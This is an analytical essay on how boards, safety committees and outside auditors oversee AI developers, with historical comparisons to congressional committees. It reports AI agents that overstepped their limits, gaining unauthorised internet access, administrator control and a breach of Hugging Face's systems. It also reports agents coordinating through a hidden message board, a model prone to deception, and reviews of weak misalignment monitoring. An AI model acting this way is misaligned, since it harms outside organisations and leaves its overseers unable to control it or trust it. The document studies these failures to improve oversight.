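Directors who sit on both boards can learn about the company's plans directly, but if they object to a decision, they may be objecting to something they approved as company directors. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market among the ten who served before Paul Christiano joined. The six include David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are OpenAI customers. These ties could make a long delay less attractive, though they don't show that anyone would overlook a danger.

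Kolter and Christiano sit only on the foundation's board. Christiano's background in AI safety should make it easier for the committee to question a technical report. In his statement on joining, he wrote that people should judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results", but the public can't yet judge much of the committee's work that way.

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates the difficulty. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions (Jackson, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, 2026). This is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a planned release,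 but it is unclear whether the committee asked for the decision, approved it, or only heard about it afterwards.

### The decisions before the Hugging Face breach

The events of July 2026 involved a decision that the committee's release reviews might never have covered. OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of several models and had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the trouble came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a committee that waited for a model to come up for release would have had no reason to ask about it.

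The table follows the account in OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face's systems were compromised between 11 and 13 July.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | No recorded shutdown |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to a cyber evaluation whose agents were using a message board | Advised that stopping the evaluation was not required |
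| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Leaders of the response did not know about the message board | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a security incident the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
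| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to evidence linking OpenAI's agents to that incident | Stopped the evaluation and informed Hugging Face |
| 23–29 July | Staff identified the remaining copies of the research models | Shut them down, the last one on 29 July |

OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the broader implications of the message board and the internet access "were not yet understood" when testing resumed. In its technical report, the company conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It added that the agents' behaviour didn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it could require several specialist teams.

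Critics put more emphasis on management's role. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that words such as "rogue" distract from the people who set the agents' goals and limits. They describe the events as 64 days of failures, in which staff ignored early signs, overrode an alert and chose to resume testing after a serious compromise. They see no evidence that OpenAI could not have controlled the agents.

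The critics are right that people made these decisions, and OpenAI's own dates support most of their timeline. But "overridden" is a strong word for what happened on 27 June, when, according to OpenAI, staff investigated the alert, found its source and misjudged how serious it was. The 64 days also run until OpenAI shut down a leftover copy of a model on 29 July, nine days after it had linked its agents to the breach. The 14 days between the advice on 27 June and the start of the compromise on 11 July are more revealing, because a different decision then could have prevented the compromise.

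By early July, OpenAI's staff collectively knew enough to be worried, but the knowledge was split between groups. The team in late May knew about the messages and the internet access. The on-call staff in June knew that agents in a cyber evaluation were using a message board. The leaders of the July response knew that agents had taken control of an internal service, but not that the agents had been communicating. Somebody with all these facts would probably have hesitated to restart the tests on 7 July.

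On 27 June, the on-call staff had real authority over the evaluation. OpenAI's executives had the formal right to stop it, but that right was of little use unless somebody told them there was a reason to. There is no public evidence that the on-call staff gained anything from their advice, so a harsher penalty for false reports would probably not have changed that advice, and might have made them less willing to record what they had found. A second opinion from the team that had seen the same behaviour in May would have been more useful.

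### What the committee heard

All the known briefings to the committee came after the breach. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that it was regularly briefing the committee on its new infrastructure controls and their effects, and that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident. A week later, OpenAI promised to go over the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

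It is unclear whether the committee heard about any of the earlier warnings. Kolter testified two weeks before the late-May observation, so his testimony can't settle this. The outside review doesn't settle it either, because OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Someone may have briefed the committee on 5 or 6 July. But if the leaders of the response gave the briefing, they could not have mentioned a message board they didn't know about. The committee would have heard that agents had compromised an internal service and that engineers were repairing it. Part-time directors with no staff of their own would have had little reason to object when testing resumed. To do better, they would have needed to hear directly from the May team or the June responders, or to have an inspector who could look for related incidents.

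Nguyen and colleagues say that a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating the incident. These investigators may eventually find out more, and it would help if they asked for the committee's briefing papers from May to July as well as the agents' logs.

### Warnings from OpenAI's own staff

At least one complaint seems to have reached people with the power to act. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes the opening of a New York Times report about two employees who emailed top executives, worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. The Times had seen the messages, and the employees said no additional security protocols followed.

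If this is accurate, employees had warned the executives about monitoring, and the release schedule influenced how the executives responded. It doesn't show that the executives knew about the agents' messages, since the employees' concern was more general. But the concern was well founded. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning did not run on the evaluations involved in the incident, and OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

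The employees wrote to executives who also had a release schedule to meet. A complaint to the committee would have reached people whose duty was to put safety first. An executive who knew that the committee had a copy might also have answered more carefully. The Times' account, as Marcus reproduces it, does not indicate whether the committee received a complaint.

OpenAI later dismissed three members of its safety staff, around the start of October, which may have made other staff less willing to complain. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the incident. Korbak, who was also the technical contact for METR, one of the outside reviewers, said OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI said all three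 had mishandled sensitive information, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident.

In a joint letter, the three wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". Because OpenAI has not published its detailed reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair. Other employees may not be able to tell either, and that is enough to discourage them from raising concerns. Suppose a researcher values her job at 50 and thinks that raising a concern carries a 10% risk of losing it. Her expected loss from speaking is 5, so she will stay silent about a danger that she values preventing at 3, even if her managers would have welcomed the warning.

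Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight existed. Whistleblowers can report only what they have seen, so independent inspectors could complement them by looking for problems nobody has reported.

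### More inspection since July

OpenAI has since moved towards routine inspection. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported in November that the company now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. This should make staff less likely to miss a warning, but it helps less when they see one and misjudge it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted that OpenAI had failed to act on warning signs as well as missing them.

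OpenAI's newer 30-minute rule on serious alerts may help with that. On 27 June, the alarm was real, but staff decided to let the activity behind it continue. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause it if OpenAI classed the alert as severe enough. The rule therefore removes some of the discretion that staff used badly in June, but it also interrupts harmless work more often.

OpenAI also plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate, who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it. OpenAI has not said who decided to resume testing on 7 July, and the planned rules would clarify decisions like that. But its description of the plan does not specify which incidents must go to the board committee.

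One simple rule would be to inform the committee whenever an agent leaves its permitted environment, before the test resumes. Under this rule, the committee would have heard about the matter in late May 2026. Its members could have asked whether other teams had seen similar behaviour without understanding the technical details. But if such incidents become common, the foundation will need to hire its own people to read the reports for the committee.

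## Can outside reviewers and auditors restore the check?

A board without its own inspectors could rely on people outside the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviews some of Anthropic's risk reports, and six large developers have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. How much this helps depends on what the reviewers can see and what they could lose by reporting bad news.

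### What a second report adds

An outside review gives the board another informed report to compare with its own team's. It also raises the chance that somebody will notice a misleading report, which gives the team more reason to be honest.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. A board that asked only whether METR agreed would not have learned how weak Anthropic's case was.

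Preparing for a review can also turn up problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found the fourth in a set that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

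Outsiders can also ask questions that staff might find awkward to ask each other. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read a draft critique by one of Anthropic's teams, interviewed key employees, and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it.

### When the company chooses the scope, the evidence and the fee

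Suppose a developer's evaluation team misses 20 serious problems. An outside reviewer who investigates independently and catches 80% of them would leave 4. But if the reviewer sees only what the team hands over, and 15 of the problems left no trace in that material, the reviewer can catch at most 5. Catching 80% of those 5 would still leave 16 of the original 20.

A company that sets the scope of a review also has a form of agenda control, because a reviewer allowed to examine only one week or one type of risk cannot report on the rest.

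The fee creates a different problem, since a reviewer may soften what it does find. Suppose future contracts with the developer are worth 4 to an auditing firm, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing them by 50 percentage points. The firm's average loss from a harsh report is then 2. A soft report risks the firm's reputation, which is worth 10, but has only a 10% chance of being exposed, so the average loss is 1 and the firm does better by being soft. If an independent fund paid the firm, and a harsh report raised the chance of losing work by only 5 points, the average loss from a harsh report would be 0.2 and the firm would do better to be honest.

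### METR's October review

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. In support, it claimed that the models probably lacked strong covert capabilities, roughly the abilities needed to do harm unnoticed. It also claimed that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

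Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which included material Anthropic had withheld from the public. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and had less access than METR's evaluators have since received.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. But they thought so mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because alignment training or safeguards would have prevented a catastrophe. Their agreement therefore offers little reassurance about more capable models. If the next model can do much more damage, Anthropic will need better evidence that the model won't try to, or that somebody would stop it.

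Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. This criticism is serious because passing a test means little if a dangerous model would probably have passed too. Suppose a board thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and safe models always pass its tests. If the model passes, that chance falls only to about 6% if 60% of dangerous models also pass, but to about 1% if only 10% of them do.

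The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could then correct the overconfidence of people who had read only the public version, without publishing the examples, which is a benefit of outside review. But it could do so only because Anthropic's staff had included the examples in the internal report.

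Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback, including to its wording and methodology, but kept its conclusions. Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic had announced better access for METR. Better access addresses how little the reviewers could see, but not their criticism of Anthropic's methods.

The August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This may catch some errors in reasoning, but it can't replace an outside review, since a misaligned model might approve a flawed assessment of itself.

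### More access, but less published evidence

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the new arrangement, under which a METR team has access to the company similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of its conclusions.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about it and speak directly to employees. They therefore depend less on what management chooses to show them. At OpenAI, an embedded evaluator might have connected the warnings that different teams saw before the Hugging Face breach.

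METR published two assessments on 5 November after seeing extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A board would want to know about that disagreement even though both sides thought the immediate risk was low, because the threshold is meant to give warning before the risk becomes high.

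The other assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, since competitors could use details of how a company speeds up its research. In 2025, METR had found Anthropic's much smaller redactions to its own first sabotage report justified on balance.

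The public can read METR's conclusions but, because of the redactions, can't check most of the best evidence for them. This puts it in much the same position as a board listening to its evaluation team. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them, which at least lets readers know where they are relying on METR's judgement.

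Anthropic's reason for the redactions doesn't apply to its own board. The directors could ask METR for the unredacted version and question its staff without executives in the room.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that the companies agreed to set up:

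- Controls that monitor what models can do, and how well aligned they are, during training and deployment.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all these groups and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

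This design addresses a weakness in OpenAI's arrangements, where the board's committee may hear about a problem only from the managers responsible for it. Under the accord, the committee should also hear from the auditor.

The accord had no dates at first, but on 3 December the White House published deadlines that the companies had agreed with its AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

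The companies may therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards exist. Auditors could use that month to point out gaps in a draft, but a company could also write standards it already knows it can pass. The wording on the board meeting is also weak, because a company that only "aims" to hold one can miss the date without breaking its promise.

All these pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and release two new models before the auditor reports. The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

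### Outside evaluation under the European code

The European Union's code of practice, which is also voluntary, requires signatories to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. Signatories must give the evaluators enough access, information and time.

The requirement has two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the code's risk assessment. The developer may also go ahead without them if it searched early and found no one qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

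The exception for similar models gives the company's own staff a good deal of influence, because they are the first to compare a new model with an old one. If they wrongly conclude that the new model is no more dangerous, the outside evaluators who might have corrected them never see it.

Evaluators under the code test the model itself, while auditors under the accord assess whether the company's controls work. The code's requirement is also tied more closely to release, because a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model around the time it puts the model on the market. The report must include any available reports from outside evaluators, or explain why there were none. That gives a regulator a chance to act, and the European Commission can fine developers that break the AI Act.

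But a research prototype that a company doesn't intend to sell, like the one behind most of the trouble at Hugging Face, might never reach that stage. The accord covers training as well as deployment, so its auditors could examine the controls on such a model if the company includes those controls in the audit's scope.

### Who is independent enough?

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a serious gap because it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep their promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships before work begins, clear statements of what the auditor did not examine, and independent review of the auditors' own work. She also recommends accreditation where appropriate.

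Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit from such rules. But Anthropic, which buys evaluations, has also acknowledged the lack of standards for what embedded evaluators should see and how they should report. Desai's interest matters more on the question of accreditation itself. An accreditor can check whether an auditor follows good procedures, but certifying that the auditor can detect a misaligned model is harder when METR doubts that a leading developer's own methods would do so. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported widespread questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

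Strict accreditation could also exclude small technical groups such as METR and favour large audit firms that know less about AI models. Desai accepts that the work needs both technical evaluators and people with auditing experience. Disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules seem worth adopting now, but accreditation in technical evaluation may have to wait until experts agree on which methods work.

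Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture shows why conflict-of-interest rules matter. Accenture will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture helps other businesses adopt AI, so reporting that Claude was unsafe could embarrass it in front of those clients. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, although it says pooled or government funding would be better once such a system exists.

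METR refuses cash from AI developers, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not a meaningful check on the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. It also accepts free use of the companies' models for research. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

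The criticism about social ties is reasonable, and a financial auditor would face much stricter rules. But these ties did not prevent METR from publicly criticising Anthropic in its October review. METR's small staff is a problem mainly if it tries to inspect everything, and a board could ask it to concentrate on major launches and serious incidents. Gyges' point about authority is the hardest to answer, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't make the company repeat an analysis or hold back a model.

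### Four tests of a real check

A board can judge an outside review by asking who picks the auditor, who sets the questions, who receives the full report, and what happens after a bad finding.

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who sets the questions | Who receives the full report | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, within the access Anthropic allows | Anthropic; the public may get a redacted version | Publication |
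| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not settled in public | Not settled in public | Not settled in public |
| White House Accord | Each company | Each company, apart from broad topics in the accord | The board committee should receive reports | The committee should ensure a fix, but there is no penalty |
| European code | Each developer | The code sets the risks; the details depend on the developer and evaluator | The developer and the AI Office | The regulator can act under the AI Act |

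The company picks the auditor in every row of the table. Executives who can choose an auditor can usually replace one, so it would be better for a board committee to choose. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could choose its own auditor and ask the company to pay, since the company already has to fund the foundation's reasonable needs.

Auditors also need some freedom to add questions. The outside review of the Hugging Face incident left out the warning signs in May and June because OpenAI had limited the dates the review covered. A company will sometimes have good reasons to refuse a request, such as protecting customers' data, but the auditor should be able to tell the board about the refusal.

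The committee should get the reviewers' full report when the executives do, before anyone negotiates the wording. An early version of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. The process improved Anthropic's report, but directors who saw only the final review could have underestimated how much its staff had missed at first. In May 2026, METR published its original review alongside the updated one, which avoids this problem.

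A bad finding should also change what happens if nobody acts. A company could agree in advance that a serious objection from the auditor puts a release on hold until the board committee votes to lift the hold. The auditor could then delay a safe model by mistake, but the committee could correct this by releasing it. If the auditor wrongly objected to one launch in ten, and the committee took a week to review each objection, mistaken objections would delay the average launch by less than a day.

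## Does delegation leave the decision with fewer people?

A board committee that can lift a hold on a release may have only three members, and its chair may decide what they discuss. Each time a board passes a decision down, fewer people can settle it. Two rough measures of this concentration are the smallest number of people whose agreement settles the outcome and the smallest number who can block it by refusing or staying silent.

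Suppose a release needs a majority of a nine-member board. Any five directors can approve or block it. If the board delegates the decision to a committee of three, any two members can approve or block it. If the committee's chair also controls its agenda, she can block the release alone by never scheduling a vote.

| Arrangement | Fewest who can approve | Fewest who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Board of nine decides | 5 | 5 |
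| Committee of three decides for the board | 2 | 2 |
| Same committee, but the chair sets the agenda | 2, including the chair | 1 |
| Committee must recommend the release before the board votes | 5, including two from the committee | 2 |

These figures assume that the model stays unreleased unless somebody approves it. If release is the default and the committee has to vote to stop it, the chair alone can allow the release by leaving the matter off the agenda.

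Delegation by a chief executive can leave the decision with more people. If she used to decide alone and now binds herself to the majority vote of a seven-person safety group, approval takes four people instead of one. If she can still overrule the group, she can approve alone, however many advisers she has. OpenAI's leadership can likewise overrule its safety advisers unless the board's Safety and Security Committee intervenes.

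Fewer people don't necessarily make worse decisions. Suppose each of nine directors misjudges a release 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of the nine will be wrong about 2% of the time, and a majority of any three about 10%. But if three specialists each make mistakes only 8% of the time, also independently, a majority of them will be wrong slightly less than 2% of the time, so they do as well as the full board. The board's advantage also shrinks if all nine directors rely on the same briefing, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

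### Chairs gain more than ordinary members

Counting votes doesn't measure the influence some members have over others. Researchers can estimate this influence in Congress by following the same people as they join committees and become chairs.

Berry and Fowler (2015), in *Cardinals or Clerics?*, first studied earmarks, sums that Congress sets aside for particular local projects. In the two Congresses from 2007 to 2010, senators on the Appropriations Committee, which controls spending, secured more than twice as much earmark money as other senators. But senators who joined the committee for the second of those Congresses had been getting almost as much before they joined. The committee seems to have attracted senators who were good at winning money, or whose states needed it, without making them any better at winning it.

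To test this more widely, Berry and Fowler assembled decades of data on federal spending and committee seats. They compared how spending changed when a member joined or left a committee with how it changed over the same period for members who stayed where they were. An ordinary seat produced no detectable gain, even on the Appropriations Committee and even for programmes within the committee's subject. Only the chairs and senior minority members of the Appropriations subcommittees won significantly more for their constituents, and only from programmes their subcommittee controlled.

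This weakens some of the evidence for the distributive theory. For example, Weingast and Marshall's comparison of grants to districts with and without a member on a relevant committee can't separate the effect of the seat from other differences between the districts. If ordinary members gain little from their seats, the committee system is harder to explain as a bargain in which every member gets control of something.

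The pattern extends beyond spending. In *Congressional committees, legislative influence, and the hegemony of chairs*, Berry and Fowler (2018) measured influence by how far a member's bills progressed, how much campaign money the member received, and how much clients paid lobbyists who had once worked for the member. Ordinary committee seats usually had small effects. In *The power of committee chairs*, their summary of both studies, they report that a member's success with bills was fairly flat before the member became a chair, then rose dramatically and stayed high for as long as the member held the post. Campaign donations began to rise slightly earlier, presumably because donors could see who was next in line.

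Most of this influence seems to come from the office, not the person. LegBranch's *If we want to improve lawmaking* compared House chairs' scores before and after they held the post, for those who left it between 1973 and 2012 and remained in Congress. Former chairs of only three committees scored higher on average than they had before becoming chair. Some former chairs had probably lost the post because their party lost its majority, which would have lowered their scores anyway.

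Berry and Fowler point out that a committee chair can hire and fire most of the staff, schedule or block hearings, and run the meetings. The head of an AI developer's safety group may have similar powers. At OpenAI, the chair of the Safety Advisory Group makes any final decision the group needs, so one person can settle its advice whatever the group's size. A company that wants such a group to include a range of views could let any two members put a question on the agenda, and could send the board their written disagreement along with the chair's conclusion.

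### Committees of outside directors

Company boards have also moved more of their work into committees. US regulators and the New York Stock Exchange first called for separate audit committees after an accounting scandal in 1938, and later scandals led to further requirements. In *Death by committee?*, Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2021) found that committees made up entirely of outside directors, who do not work for the company, held 25% of all directors' meetings in 1996 and 45% in 2010.

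Delegating to committees of outsiders was meant to keep executives from supervising themselves, but it may also have done harm. In a 2016 draft of the paper, the researchers found evidence that delegation had hindered communication between the executives on a board and its independent directors. After the governance reforms of the early 2000s, average Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets, fell by 4.1%. *Do board committees hinder decision-making?*, an account from Tumarkin's university in UNSW BusinessThink, makes the stronger claim that giving formal authority to all-outsider committees hurt boards' decisions and their companies' performance.

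Market value is a poor measure of a safety committee's work, because a committee that did its job by stopping a profitable but dangerous release might well lower it. The finding about communication is more relevant, since a committee of outsiders can exclude the people with a commercial interest but also lose much of what those people know.

OpenAI's arrangements reduce this problem a little. Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, isn't a director of the corporation, but he can attend its board meetings and hear what the executives know. The White House Accord asks for independent board committees at five other companies, which will face the same choice between keeping executives out of the room and inviting them to answer questions before the committee votes.

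### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The United States once gave a small group of legislators nearly complete control over a dangerous new technology. In 1946, Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that ran the country's nuclear programme, and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee it. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), written after a national commission had suggested the committee as a model for overseeing intelligence, describes how the joint committee became one of the most powerful in the history of Congress.

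Bills that mainly concerned atomic energy went only to the committee. By law, the agency had to keep it "fully and currently informed". It employed about 20 staff at a time when most committees could have only four professionals and six clerks. In 1954, Congress required the Defense Department to keep the committee informed too, and let the committee classify its own information, which helped it keep secrets from other committees.

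Even senior legislators knew little about atomic weapons unless they belonged to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

In practice, ten members of the committee could often settle a question that formally needed 267 members of Congress. A motion in the committee needed ten of the 18 votes, while passing a law in 1946 took majorities of both chambers, or 218 representatives and 49 senators if everyone voted. When the committee was largely united, Congress almost always followed it, even if the administration was strongly opposed. The committee sent the same bill to both chambers, so neither had a rival version to choose. On the rare occasions when the chambers passed different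 versions, committee members negotiated for both sides.

The committee was fairly passive until late 1949, when it began to press the agency to expand its programmes. From 1951, the agency had to submit certain decisions to the committee and wait before acting, which gave the committee time to block them. The wait was 30 days for sharing restricted data with other countries. The committee seldom needed to block anything, because it insisted on information while a decision was still open and could therefore take part in making it. Craig Hosmer, a committee member, complained in 1960 that there was only a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which policies were the committee's to decide and which were the agency's.

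As the informational theory predicts, the committee built up expertise and the rest of Congress relied on it. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who studied the committee in 1961, concluded that American nuclear technology would almost certainly have been considerably less advanced without the committee. But its members were committed to developing nuclear power, so they had the least reason to look for problems, while other legislators who might have looked lacked the committee's access to information.

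The overseers also grew close to the agency. According to Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3*, a hostile history of the committee, staff moved back and forth between the committee and the agency, and James Ramey went from running the committee's staff to serving as an agency commissioner. The magazine also claims that members steered spending to their own states and districts. Green and Rosenthal found that geography seldom divided the committee, but both accounts could be right, since members had little reason to fight over the spending if each got a share.

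In the early 1970s, more members of Congress began to worry about the safety of nuclear plants, and critics objected that the agency was both promoting nuclear power and regulating it. Some of the Joint Committee's own members came to share these doubts, and the committee lost the unity that had made it so hard to resist. In 1974, Congress split the agency into a regulator and a research body, and the House gave another committee oversight of civilian nuclear energy. Two years later, the campaign group Common Cause called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Congress voted to abolish the committee in August 1977.

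The law that did so, *Public Law 95-110* (1977), kept the committee's most useful power, the right to full and current information, but gave it to every committee with jurisdiction over the relevant agencies. That right alone doesn't guarantee influence. The Congressional Research Service notes that the House and Senate intelligence committees have had the same words in their founding rules since the 1970s, and the 2004 commission still considered their oversight dysfunctional.

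### What differs in a private company

Congress needed a new law to remove the Joint Committee and took three decades to pass one. A safety team is unlikely to dominate a company against the chief executive's wishes, because she can break it up in a day. The committee may be more like a small group of executives and senior researchers who want to build the next model, have the best access to it, and are as enthusiastic about their technology as the committee was about its own.

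Such a group could also escape notice more easily. The Joint Committee had rivals in Congress that wanted its jurisdiction, and campaigners could study power plants that were already running. Few people outside an AI developer can examine a model before its release, and no rival department has a right to demand the files. Like the atomic programme, the developer has good reasons for secrecy, since a leak could help a competitor or an attacker. The board may be the only body that can both see the evidence and replace the people in charge.

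### When nobody owns the whole risk

Splitting up a powerful subgroup creates a different danger, because each part may assume that another is dealing with a problem. This can be hard to judge from outside, as in a dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

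Constantin points out that the two sides agree on more than this suggests, since both describe separate senior leaders for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI added that these leaders, and another for AI self-improvement, report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its own article.

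Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now has the whole picture. If OpenAI's description is accurate, Jain does, so someone is still responsible. But she has many other duties, and it is unclear whether anyone below her has the job of combining the findings. Without such a person, the company could miss a danger that spans two subjects, as in the earlier example of break-ins. However, specialists may understand cyber risk better inside a cyber team than in a separate group.

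Responsibility can lapse even if everyone is conscientious. Suppose several teams could each check a model for a problem. The check costs a team 1, and a missed problem costs every team 10. A team on its own will always check. If there are two, each is tempted to leave the work to the other. In the model's symmetric equilibrium, each team skips the check just often enough that the others gain nothing by changing how often they check. With n teams, the probability q that any one of them skips it satisfies:

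10 × qⁿ⁻¹ = 1

For two teams, q is 0.1, so the chance that both skip the check is 0.1², or 1%. The chance that every team skips it rises to about 3% for three teams and 7.5% for nine. Adding teams makes it more likely that nobody checks, even though each new team could have done the check. The teams can avoid this by agreeing beforehand whose job it is.

### A safety lead for teams of AI agents

An experiment with AI agents, models that carry out tasks with some independence, gives some support to naming one person. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. The experiment covered five of Anthropic's Claude models.

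In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and each treatment cost $4,000. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which cost at least $108,000, or an average of $1,080 for each of the 100 patients.

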